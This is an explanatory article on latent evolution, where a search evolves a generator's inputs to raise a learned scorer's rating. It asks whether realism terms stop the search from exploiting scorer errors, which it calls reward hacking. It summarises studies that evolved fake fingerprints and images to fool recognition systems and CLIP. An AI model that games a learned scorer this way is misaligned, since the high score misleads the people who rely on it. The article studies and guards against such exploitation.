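# Realism terms in the fitness function of latent evolution: do they stop the search from exploiting its scorer?

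## What is latent evolution, and how does it exploit a learned scorer?

Latent evolution searches for outputs of a generative model that have a wanted property. The generator is a trained network that turns a vector of numbers into an output such as an image or a molecule. A learned scorer then rates each output for the property, for example how well an image fits a caption. The search varies the input vectors, keeps the ones whose outputs score well and repeats the process from those, without changing either model's weights.

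*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, under the name latent variable evolution, in a study of fingerprint recognition. *Evolutionary Generative Models* (Correia, Baeta and Martins, 2024), a handbook survey, credits them with the idea and lists later uses that include clothing designs and video-game levels. Recent work applies the same loop to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting array. Here the search evolves the starting noise instead of a generator's input vector.

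The scorer's rating, or target score, is only a stand-in for the quality the user wants. Exploitation is a rise in a learned score without a matching rise in that quality. Papers on diffusion models usually call this reward hacking.

### The generator and the discriminator

Many of the generators in this field come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an output. The discriminator receives either a real example from the training data or one of the generator's outputs, and estimates which of the two it has. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real from generated more accurately and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more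 mistakes.

In the original version the discriminator outputs a probability D(x) that an example x is real. Its training raises the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and the generator's training lowers it, where z is a random latent vector and G(z) is the output made from it. The contest has an ideal end point at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. A discriminator in that state would be useless as a judge of realism. Actual training stops well short of it, so the discriminator normally keeps some power to tell real from generated. A common later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, replaces the probability with an unbounded score. Either way, making images requires only the generator, and the discriminator is left over as a spare judge.

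The latent vectors used in training come from a fixed distribution, typically with each number drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The latent space is the space of all such vectors. A vector of hundreds of numbers drawn this way almost always has a length close to the square root of its number of entries (about 22.6 for 512 entries), so nearly all training vectors lie close to the surface of a sphere. Training shapes the generator's behaviour near that surface. The generator also produces an output for any other vector, but those outputs were not evaluated during training.

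### One generation of the search

Grabe, Zhu and Agirrezabal (2022), in *Fashion Style Generation*, give a clear worked example. They trained a GAN on more than 200,000 photographs of outfits and wanted it to produce designs in a chosen style. For the scorer they took a network trained to recognise clothing attributes, used it to summarise each real outfit, and fitted a statistical model that sorted the outfits into 150 style clusters. The fitness of a generated design was the probability, between 0 and 1, that it belonged to the target cluster. Their search ran as follows:

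1. The program draws 100 or 200 latent vectors at random, each with 512 numbers.
2. The generator turns every vector into a picture.
3. The scorer gives every picture a fitness.
4. The program picks three or six vectors at random, copies the fittest of them into the next generation, and repeats this until the population is full. It also sets aside an untouched copy of the best vector of all.
5. Some pairs of selected vectors swap about half their numbers (crossover). Ten fresh random vectors join the population. Some vectors then mutate, which means that the program adds random noise to about half of their numbers.

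Steps 2 to 5 make up one generation, and each run lasted 500 generations. The population was 200, so the scorer rated roughly 100,000 pictures per run to find a single good one.

This is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, crossover and mutation. The other common choice is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps a probability distribution over vectors. Each generation, it samples candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, ranks them by fitness, moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best, and reshapes the spread to make steps that worked more likely (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). Both methods select the candidates that score higher, regardless of why they do.

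The main reason to use either method is that it doesn't need gradients, which describe how a small change to the input would change the score. Gradients may be unavailable because the scorer is a commercial product that returns only a result, like the fingerprint matcher in the study by Bontrager and colleagues. Their fitness was also a count of matches, which changes in whole-number steps and so has no useful gradient. Avoiding gradients can also save memory and time. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, evolved the starting noise of diffusion models and needed 55% to 76% less graphics memory than gradient-based methods, with running times 72% to 80% shorter.

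### How selection finds the scorer's errors

Selection alone can lead the search to the scorer's weaknesses. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an error. High-scoring candidates will then tend to have both high quality and errors in their favour, and stronger selection increases both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a winner's margin over the average is error. This case is fairly benign, since quality still rises at half the rate of the score. Exploitation is worse when a few candidates have very large errors, because a search that rates 100,000 pictures has a good chance of finding one, and that candidate's descendants can then take over the population with no gain in quality.

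Something like this seems to have happened in the fashion study. Some evolved designs did resemble their target, such as a high-fitness design for a style defined by an open denim jacket over darker trousers. But another design reached the maximum fitness even though, according to Grabe and colleagues, a human judge might not accept it as a valid outfit. The project began as a master's thesis, *Evolutionary Search for Fashion Styles in the Latent Space* (Grabe, 2021), which describes a picture with a fitness of 1.0 for which the scorer must have relied on something other than the visible clothing. The scorer also made the opposite error, giving a score of zero to a design with a camouflage pattern much like its target.

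This evidence is only suggestive. The search is a direct example of latent evolution, but apart from the fitness function, only the researchers judged the designs, and they did so by eye. Grabe calls the illustrated runs "cherry-picked" from 80, and some runs never gained any fitness. For the weakest parameter settings, the best fitness averaged 0.2 over five runs, about what one complete success and four complete failures would give. It is also hard to tell whether the search exploited the scorer or the scorer was simply poor. According to the thesis, two of the 150 clusters seemed to depend more on the person wearing the clothes than on the clothes, so a design could match such a cluster perfectly and still miss any style a person would recognise.

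Two security studies give firmer evidence because the researchers set out to find the scorer's errors. Bontrager and colleagues used CMA-ES in the latent space of a GAN to search for synthetic partial fingerprints that a recognition system would match to many different people. The images belonged to nobody, so every match was false and the entire target score came from exploiting the scorer. At a setting meant to accept one mismatched pair of prints in a thousand, a single evolved image matched about 23% of people whose prints had not been used in the search. The evolved prints also produced unusually many false matches, though usually fewer, on two other recognition systems that were not part of the fitness function. The search had therefore found weaknesses that were not limited to one system, so a control scorer (one kept out of the fitness function) may share the weakness it is supposed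 to reveal.

The second study concerns CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a caption and is a popular scorer for image search. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for single images that CLIP would rate above genuine pictures on many unrelated captions at once. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, so the search had no GAN or discriminator. When the search targeted 25 object categories, one evolved image outscored about 98% of the real photographs of those objects. To a person, the images found this way look unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions.

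Freiberger and colleagues then tried to repair the scorer. CLIP places images and captions in somewhat separate regions of its internal space, and they traced much of the weakness to that gap. After they narrowed it, the original evolved image outscored only about 1% of the real photographs. But a new search against the repaired model found an image that outscored about 39% of them. The repair helped a good deal, but testing it only on the old image would have greatly overstated its effect.

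Both teams wanted false scores, so their results show that this kind of search can find them, but not how often a designer who wants good pictures will get them too. In either case, if the fitness consists only of the target score, the search cannot tell a good picture from one the scorer overrates.

### Why the generator limits exploitation without preventing it

The generator may limit this exploitation, because the search can reach only images the generator can produce, and a generator trained on faces or fingerprints will mostly produce faces or fingerprints. There is some evidence for this in the CLIP study, where the researchers also used gradients to search over pixels directly. On the titles of ten famous paintings, that search reached match scores of about 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the evolved image and about 0.3 for the genuine paintings. Freiberger and colleagues attribute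 the gap between the two searches partly to the narrower space open to the evolved image and partly to the lack of gradients. Their comparison changed both at once, so we can't tell how much protection came from the generator, but it was not enough to keep the evolved image from outscoring the genuine paintings.

Part of the explanation is that a generator can produce a much wider range of outputs than it usually does. Mutation pushes latent vectors away from the region used in training, even when selection does not. In the fashion study, each mutation added noise as large as the original draw to about half of a vector's numbers. Without selection or crossover, ten such mutations would raise the average variance of those numbers from one to six and make the vector about 2.4 times as long as the ones used in training. Bontrager and colleagues found that, for some of their fingerprints, the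 average latent value lay more than three standard deviations outside the training distribution, and the images were visibly more distorted. A single random number falls that far out about once in 370 draws, and a vector of a hundred numbers would practically never do so on average. They did not regard the distortion as a problem because the software still recognised the images as fingerprints, but it would be a problem for a designer who wanted realistic output.

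Jajal and colleagues give the same warning for diffusion models: evolved noise can drift into regions that training rarely covered, which lowers image quality. One of their solutions is to search only over rotations of a starting vector, which preserve its length and so keep it on the shell. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the search by freezing the fine patterns in the starting noise and evolving only the coarse ones. According to the paper, gradient-based methods often raise the score through fine patterns that damage the image, and freezing those patterns prevents this.

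Such restrictions are sensible and take little compute, but they only constrain the vector and don't correct the scorer's errors. A vector of ordinary length can still give a malformed picture, because no generator is perfect even on the inputs it trained with. The fingerprint generator produced smudged ridges without any evolution. Its unevolved images also had about twice the false match rate of real prints, apparently because it reproduced common features too often. If one ordinary output in ten thousand is malformed in a way the scorer rates highly, a user who samples a few pictures will probably never see it, but a search that rates 100,000 and breeds from the best very likely will find it.

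In all three studies, fitness was the target score alone, so candidates were not penalised for being distorted or unlike the data. The usual proposal is to add a realism term that penalises such candidates. If the generator came from a GAN, the discriminator is an obvious source for this term, because it has already been trained to tell real data from generated data. Other designs add more scorers, or penalise candidates far from the training data or the starting point. Some add a novelty term, which favours candidates unlike those already found, to stop the population from converging on one overrated design. It is uncertain whether any of these additions reduces exploitation, because a discriminator or second scorer is also a learned model with errors, and the search will select for those errors too.

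## How is a realism term combined with the target score?

When each candidate has both a target score and a realism score, the search needs a rule for ranking candidates. The usual rules are to add the two scores, to compare candidates on each score separately, or to require a minimum realism score and rank the rest by target score alone. The same population can have different winners under different rules.

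The target score of the generator's output G(z) is S(G(z)), and its realism term is R(G(z)). In this example, both run from 0 to 1 and the search has found three candidates. A looks plausible but only partly has the wanted property. C scores almost perfectly on the property, but the discriminator rates it as almost certainly fake. B lies between them.

### The weighted sum

The simplest rule adds the two scores:

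F(z) = S(G(z)) + λR(G(z))

The weight λ is zero or positive and sets how much the target score must rise to offset a loss of realism. At λ = 0.5, for example, the search accepts a 0.10 drop in realism if the target score rises by more than 0.05.

| Candidate | Target score | Realism | F at λ = 0.1 | F at λ = 0.5 | F at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
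| C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

C wins at λ = 0.1, B at 0.5 and A at 1. B wins for any λ between 0.3 and about 0.67.

The weighted sum works with any search method, including CMA-ES, because it produces a single number. But the designer has to fix the trade-off before seeing any results. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who developed an early genetic algorithm for several objectives, objected that the solution depends largely on the weights and that one designer's choice may not suit another. *ParetoSlider* (2026) raises the same objection to summing rewards when training diffusion models by reinforcement learning, because the trained model is limited to one trade-off.

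Some designs multiply the scores instead. Neumann, Pyromallis and Alexander (2018), in *Evolution of Images with Diversity and Constraints Using a Generator Network*, ran CMA-ES in the latent spaces of GANs trained on faces and butterflies. Their targets were simple formulas for features such as hue and symmetry, not learned scorers, and they judged the pictures by eye. Their discriminator gave the most realistic images a score of zero, so the search minimised the feature value times the absolute value of the discriminator's score. A product needs no λ, because multiplying one score by a constant changes every candidate's fitness in the same proportion. But it still fixes a trade-off, since an image with a discriminator score near zero has near-perfect fitness here whatever its colour. This may be why the mean hue of the evolved faces stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

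Neumann and colleagues then stopped rewarding realism beyond a cut-off. The hue range widened to 0.03–0.49, but the published ranges for saturation, smoothness and symmetry did not change. The published formula sets the realism factor to zero past the cut-off. Multiplying by zero would give all such images the same score, so the actual program presumably combined the scores differently.

### Why λ depends on the model

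A suitable λ depends on the scale of the realism term R, and discriminators have no common scale. R affects the ranking only through its differences between candidates, so adding 100 to every candidate's R leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling those differences doubles their influence on the fitness.

Even a single discriminator can give R on two scales. One that outputs a probability usually computes it from an unbounded raw score, and a programmer can use either number. For A, B and C, the raw scores would be about 2.2, 0.4 and −2.2. The pictures and their order of realism are the same on both scales, but with raw scores A wins at λ = 0.5 instead of B, and B wins only for weights between about 0.06 and 0.11.

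The scale of the discriminator's output also varies between models, depending on its design, loss function and training time. A discriminator that has learned to reject nearly everything its generator makes might output probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01. At λ = 0.5, these differences barely affect the fitness, and the search behaves much as it would without a realism term. If a Wasserstein GAN's scores vary by hundreds, the realism term would far outweigh the target score at the same λ. A weight that worked for one model therefore can't be relied on for another.

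In *Inspirational Adversarial Image Generation*, Rozière, Riviere and colleagues (2019) searched GAN latent spaces for images resembling a reference picture, using both gradient and evolutionary methods. They scaled the weights so that each term varied by a similar amount, which means the weights mostly reflect the terms' units rather than their importance. One setting gave a weight of 50 to pixel similarity, 1 to similarity in the features of an image-recognition network and 0.1 to the discriminator. They recommend reducing the discriminator's weight if its scores are very large.

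A program can do this scaling automatically. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that subtracts each reward's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates because of its scale. For A, B and C, giving the two normalised scores equal weight is equivalent to a λ of about 0.43, and B wins. *Multi-GRPO* (2025), also on reinforcement learning, reports that normalising each reward separately gave a better balance than adjusting one weight. Raising the weight on a model of human preferences improved that score but lowered the rewards for text and colour. In a long evolutionary search, though, the population becomes more uniform and the standard deviations shrink, so normalisation would magnify differences too small to matter.

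*Tarsier* (Roziere, Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2020) runs an evolutionary search over noise inside a super-resolution GAN, which turns a low-resolution picture into a sharper one. It measures quality and realism as changes from the picture made without noise, and replaces each positive change x with log(1 + x). If one score's scale grows tenfold, each large gain in that score then adds about 2.3 more to the fitness, so strong candidates keep nearly the same order. The logarithm also limits how much overrating a picture raises its fitness. *Tarsier* reports satisfactory results on several datasets with every weight set to 1. But small gains remain sensitive to scale, because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. The datasets also all used the same GAN, so the results don't show that these weights would suit another discriminator.

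Designers still commonly set the weights by hand. *NoisEasier* (2026) and *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) both optimise the starting noise of image or video generators, and give each of four reward models its own weight because their scales differ. Even with perfect normalisation, the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give realism.

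### Ranking by Pareto dominance

Pareto ranking needs no λ because it doesn't add the scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A, B and C are all on it, because each step from A to B to C raises the target score and lowers realism.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). *Generating Images from Caption and Vice Versa* (Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini, 2021) used it for latent evolution, with CLIP's match score and a discriminator's loss as the two objectives.

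Suppose the population has room for three members. Parents A, B and C have produced offspring P (0.70, 0.80), Q (0.75, 0.40) and T (0.50, 0.30).

1. The program pools parents and offspring, so that a good parent can survive. Six candidates now compete for three places.
2. It finds all the candidates that nothing dominates, which are A, P, B and C. These form the first front. It sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest. Q forms the second front and T the third, because Q beats T on both scores. This step is non-dominated sorting.
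3. It fills the new population one front at a time. Here the first front has four members for three places, so the program needs a way to choose among them.
4. It calculates each member's crowding distance, which measures how isolated the member is. For each objective, it sorts the front by score and gives the two end members an infinite distance. For every other member, it takes the gap between the neighbours on either side and divides it by the range of that objective. It then adds the results for all objectives. P gets 0.20/0.35 + 0.30/0.80, or about 0.95. B gets 0.25/0.35 + 0.70/0.80, or about 1.59.
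5. It keeps the members with the largest distances: A, C and B. P drops out because it has the closest neighbours.

The program chooses each parent by drawing two candidates at random and taking the one from the better front, or the less crowded one if they share a front.

Switching the discriminator from probabilities to raw scores would leave all the fronts unchanged, although it could alter some crowding distances. Pareto ranking can also keep compromises that a weighted sum misses. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, show that a weighted sum may be unable to reach some points on a front that bends inwards, whatever the weights. For example, if B's realism were 0.40 instead of 0.60, B would still be on the front but would never have the highest weighted sum. C would beat it at any λ below 0.5, and A would beat it at any λ above 0.4. As λ rose, the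 winner would change directly from the least realistic candidate to the most realistic one.

However, NSGA-II by itself offers little protection against exploitation. Barring ties, no other candidate can dominate the one with the highest target score, and its infinite crowding distance then secures its place in the next generation, even if its realism is zero. If that score comes from an error in the scorer, the algorithm will still keep the candidate and breed from it. It will do the same with a candidate that the realism term wrongly scores highest.

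The search also ends with a set of candidates, so someone still has to pick one. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) evolved image-processing pipelines rather than latent vectors. From about the fifth of twenty generations, the solutions gathered in four or five regions along the front, and users could then select a pipeline to suit their needs. In latent evolution, a user who takes the highest target score will get C, and the realism term will have had no effect on the choice. Exploits may well collect at the high-scoring end of the front. Choosing a point nearer the middle takes the same kind of judgement as setting λ, but the user can look at the outputs first.

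Adding more realism terms makes Pareto ranking harder, because a candidate can stay on the front by scoring well on only one of them. NSGA-II has known difficulties with many objectives, and *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proposes a revised crowding distance to address them.

### A minimum level of realism

A designer who cares about realism only up to a point can make it a constraint:

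maximise S(G(z)) subject to R(G(z)) ≥ r

With r = 0.5, C is ineligible and B wins because its target score is higher than A's. The designer doesn't need an exchange rate between the two scores, but r still depends on the discriminator's scale. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold from the data. Its main method uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial with a statistical model of earlier results and can search the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Each candidate's score from a critic, which is similar to the discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, must be at least the average score of the training examples. This threshold moves with the critic's scale, so it can carry over between models. It is also strict, because about half of the real examples would fail if the critic's scores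 are symmetric around their average.

The search also needs a way to handle candidates that break the constraint. Neumann and colleagues tried discarding images below a realism threshold, and CMA-ES stopped making progress. One likely reason is that discarded images give the search no information about which came closest to the threshold. Deb and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates in pairs. A candidate that meets the constraint beats one that doesn't. If both meet it, the one with the better target score wins, and if neither does, the one that misses by less wins. Even a population in which every candidate fails can therefore move towards the threshold. Candidates that meet the threshold gain nothing from further realism, so selection for the target score may keep them close to it.

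The Lagrangian form turns the constraint back into a sum:

L(z, λ) = S(G(z)) + λ[R(G(z)) − r], with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term −λr is the same for every candidate, so candidates rank the same as under the weighted sum. The practical difference is that the program can adjust λ, raising it when the current winner breaks the constraint and lowering it when the winner is more realistic than required. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning that adjusts the input noise of a model that generates actions, although its constraint limits changes to the noise, not the realism of the output. Yao and colleagues also adapt λ during the search. They warn that too small a value leaves the target score unreliable and too large a value prevents the search from exploring. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization*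 (2025) instead fixes λ at 5 or 10, depending on the task.

Adjusting λ may not settle on one winner. Suppose r = 0.5 and λ starts at 0.1. C wins but misses the threshold by 0.4, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.3, B wins and exceeds the threshold by 0.1, so λ falls until C wins again. At exactly 0.3 the two tie at 0.83, even though only B meets the constraint. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses one in an evolutionary search for control policies, multiplying the square by half of a second weight, μ. If μ = 1 and λ = 0.3, C's total falls to 0.75 and B wins clearly.

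### A candidate that wins under every rule

Now suppose the search finds E, with a target score of 0.93 and a realism of 0.85. Its weighted sum is about 1.02 at λ = 0.1, 1.36 at 0.5 and 1.78 at 1. It beats A, B and C at all three weights, and would do so at any weight between about 0.03 and 6.6. E also meets the constraint R ≥ 0.5 and has the highest target score of the candidates that do. It replaces B on the Pareto front because it is better on both scores. A and C stay on the front, since A is slightly more realistic and C has a slightly higher target score, but most users would choose E.

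E may be a convincing picture with the right property, as the designer wanted, or a malformed picture that both the target scorer and the discriminator overrate. The scores would be the same in both cases, and every rule here uses only the scores. A stricter threshold wouldn't separate the two cases either. At r = 0.90 the constraint would reject E and pick A, whether E was an exploit or the best picture the search had found.

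## How can exploitation be told apart from real improvement?

To tell whether candidate E was a good picture or an exploit, we need a judge from outside the fitness function and a rough estimate of how much error to expect in a winning score.

### How much of a winning score is error

The earlier example gives a rough estimate of how much of a top score is error. Let the target score be s = q + e, where the quality q and the error e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6, and half of that is error.

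| Candidates rated | Expected winning score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

The winner's expected error keeps growing with the size of the search, but slowly. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses a general upper limit on this error. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of scale σ, the winner's expected error among K candidates is at most σ√(2 ln K). With σ = 1, the limit is 3.7 for 1,000 candidates and 4.8 for 100,000.

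The quality of the scorer matters more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule, which for averages of zero is

E[q | s] = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

If the errors have four times the variance of true quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 7.25 but an expected quality of only 1.45. Its score is higher than the top score a more accurate scorer would give, even though the candidate itself is worse than the one that scorer would select.

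This model is too optimistic for latent evolution, because it can't produce the worst kind of exploitation, in which quality falls as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used reinforcement learning and best-of-many selection to raise a learned score for language models, and found that the "gold" score, which stood in for true quality, sometimes fell as the learned score rose. Either the errors did not fit this model's assumptions, or something besides ordinary selection error caused the falls.

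The model also treats candidates as separate draws, whereas evolution makes new candidates from the highest-scoring ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) links the same arithmetic to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much the offspring of selected parents will improve. An animal that grew large because it was well fed doesn't pass that advantage on. But a scorer's error depends on the picture, so a slightly mutated copy of an overrated picture will probably be overrated too. Errors can then build up over generations, which the table doesn't capture.

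Rating the winner again with the same learned scorer does not reveal exploitation, because the scorer normally gives the same picture the same rating every time. A different judge is needed to reveal its error. Repeating a measurement does help when the error is random noise, since the second measurement has a fresh error that averages zero. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* remeasured some of its results for this reason.

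### Control scorers in molecule design

In the model, suppose the target scorer picks its highest-rated candidate out of 1,000. A control scorer with independent errors would give that candidate an average score of 2.29, equal to its average true quality. The average gap between the target and control scores would then equal the target scorer's average error on that candidate. The gap would be smaller if the two scorers shared errors.

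*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to drug design. The target score was a prediction of whether a molecule would act on a particular protein. There were three datasets, for the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, with 842, 667 and 842 molecules. Only 40, 140 and 59 of these were active. For each protein, the test ran as follows:

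1. The researchers divided the molecules at random into two halves with the same proportion of active ones.
2. They trained a random forest on the first half. This is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. It served as the target score.
3. They trained a second forest on the same half with a different random seed. A molecule that only the first forest rates highly must owe its score to quirks of that one model.
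4. They trained a third forest on the other half, to reveal errors that came from the particular molecules in the first half.
5. They ran three search methods ten times each, with only the first forest in the fitness, and tracked all three scores.

The three methods were a genetic algorithm that edits molecules directly, a text generator repeatedly retrained on its own best molecules, and particle swarm optimisation. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of points through a generator's latent space and shares information among them about where scores are high. It uses no gradients, so it is closely related to latent evolution.

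All three methods raised the target score faster than either control score, on all three proteins. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the third forest's score sometimes stalled or fell while the target score kept rising. The gap was larger for this forest than for the one trained on the same half, which suggests the training molecules mattered more than the random seed. The winning molecules also moved closer to the active molecules in the first half. Many contained reactive groups or long chains that chemists could not realistically make.

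Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting errors specific to the scorer and its data. They advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

### Did the search cause the gap?

That conclusion assumes that the three forests would have agreed about high-scoring molecules without a search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested this assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They held out a tenth of each dataset, trained the forests on the rest as before, and scored the held-out molecules. Few of these had high scores, so they added close chemical variants to make the held-out set ten times larger.

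Even before any search, the molecules with the highest target scores had third-forest scores that differed from their target scores by about 0.3 on average, on all three datasets. On EGFR, the top molecules had target scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but control scores below 0.2. The selection model predicts a similar gap, since the best of 1,000 ordinary candidates has an error of 2.29 even if no search has altered any of them.

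Langevin and colleagues then used the set-aside molecules to predict the control scores at each stage of a search from the target scores it had reached. The actual control scores did not fall below the 95% range of these predictions, so disagreement between the forests could account for the entire gap. The comparison is weakest for the highest scores, because none of the set-aside EGFR molecules scored above 0.6.

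They then built two tasks on which the scorers agreed from the start. For the enzyme ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data, which left 64 molecules per half. For JAK2, they kept the data but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single molecules. They reran the same three search methods and found no major gap between target and control scores.

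This doesn't fully rule out exploitation. The new runs started from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a large chemical database, so the searches also began closer to the training data. Pairing similar molecules makes the control scorer more like the target scorer, so the two may have agreed because there was less exploitation or because the control was less independent. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still exploit errors, and that some of the molecules were poor even when the scores agreed. The text generator, for instance, produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

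Renz and colleagues showed that a molecule's target score can be much higher than its score from an equally plausible scorer, including after a gradient-free search of a latent space. Langevin and colleagues showed that such a gap doesn't necessarily mean the search made the scorer less reliable than it already was on real molecules. Neither team made the molecules and measured their activity, so the true size of the error is unknown.

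If the scorer already overrates real, high-scoring molecules by 0.3, a discriminator that kept the search to perfectly realistic molecules would leave that error in place. A realism term can be expected to remove only the additional error that appears when the search moves away from the data.

In *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023) separate two sources of error that both earlier studies mixed. One comes from limited data. The other would remain even with unlimited data, because the scorer's type of model can't represent the true property exactly. This second error tends to grow as the search moves away from the training molecules. They measured both in a reinforcement learning experiment that built molecules directly, with no latent space. A model trained on a large database stood in for the real property,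 so they could calculate the true result.

With 128 training molecules, the error from the type of model was about twice the error from limited data. A control scorer of the same type, trained on different molecules from the same source, shares the model-type error, so it can reveal only the limited-data error, which here would be about a third of the total. Even this measurement is unreliable, because the control scorer also has limited data. Kajino and colleagues got better estimates by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data, but these were still too low.

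*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows a similar problem outside molecule design. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities where no method could beat random assignment. A standard approach, which uses predictive models both to choose and to evaluate the assignments, estimated employment gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that large false gains are possible even when the models are accurate on new data and the evaluation uses a separate model trained on separate data. A good control scorer should therefore differ from the target scorer in its type of model as well as its training data. Human raters or laboratory measurements are better controls.

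### Comparing runs at the same target score

Suppose a designer adds a discriminator to the fitness, and the target score then overstates quality by less. The realism term may have made the search more reliable or only slowed it down. In the selection model, rating 100 candidates instead of 1,000 reduces the winner's error from 2.29 to 1.77, but quality falls by the same amount. A realism term that weakened selection on the target score could have the same effect without steering the search away from any of the scorer's mistakes.

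Comparing the runs at the same target score helps show whether the realism term improves quality or only slows the search. If the run without the term passed through a score of 3.55 on its way to 4.58, its best candidate at that point had an expected quality of 1.77, the same as in the slower run with the term. A useful realism term would give higher quality at that score.

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) used a comparison of this kind. It studied reinforcement learning that changes the weights of an image generator, not a search over latent vectors. The method divides denoising into three stages. It rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise. Middle steps receive the target score plus a term that encourages variety. The last stage omits the target score and penalises departures from the picture the original model would have made.

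They trained this method and six others until each had a learned aesthetics score close to 6.0, up from 5.51 for the original generator, and then computed twelve other measures. The final aesthetics scores were only loosely matched, ranging from 5.96 to 6.07. This method was near the bottom at 5.967, so some of the others had optimised the score further.

The fairest comparison is with D3PO, which reached almost the same aesthetic score as the new method, 5.970. On PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pictures, the original generator scored 21.29, the new method 21.56 and D3PO 21.10, so D3PO's gain in aesthetics came with a fall in PickScore. The new method also did better on Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set, with a distance of 49 against 72 for D3PO. Two generators with almost the same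 target score can therefore differ a good deal on measures outside the fitness function.

This experiment still doesn't isolate a realism term, because the methods differ in many ways. An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, comes closer. With PickScore as the target, removing only the last-stage penalty lowered CLIP's caption-match score from 0.244 to 0.241 and the aesthetics score from 5.81 to 5.77. These differences favour the penalty, but they are small and reported without margins of error.

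Yan and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures, and the new method won most of the comparisons. But two of the four rival generators had no reward training, and the researchers did not match the other two to the new method on target score. The comparisons therefore can't show which method gives better pictures at a given score.

### Equal budgets, outside judges and longer runs

A comparison at equal target score ignores how much searching it took to reach that score. A realism term might give slightly better pictures at a given score but need ten times as many candidates, in which case the designer might do better with a plain search and a person to reject the bad results. The runs should therefore also have equal budgets. *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* compares molecule generators under limits on either the number of scorer calls or the computing time. The time limit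 matters here because running a discriminator also takes time. If that halved the number of candidates from 1,000 to 500, the winner's expected quality in the selection model would fall from 2.29 to 2.15, a modest loss that even a fairly weak realism term could make up.

Both runs need evaluators that the search did not use, for the target property and for realism. The molecules with sulphur–sulphur bonds had control scores that matched their target scores, so checking activity alone would not have caught them. The opposite failure is a realistic image that lacks the target property. If the search selected for the discriminator's score, a rise in that score is not evidence of better realism. It helps to run the same evaluators on real examples and unevolved generator outputs with similar target scores, as Langevin and colleagues did, to see how much of the error existed before the search.

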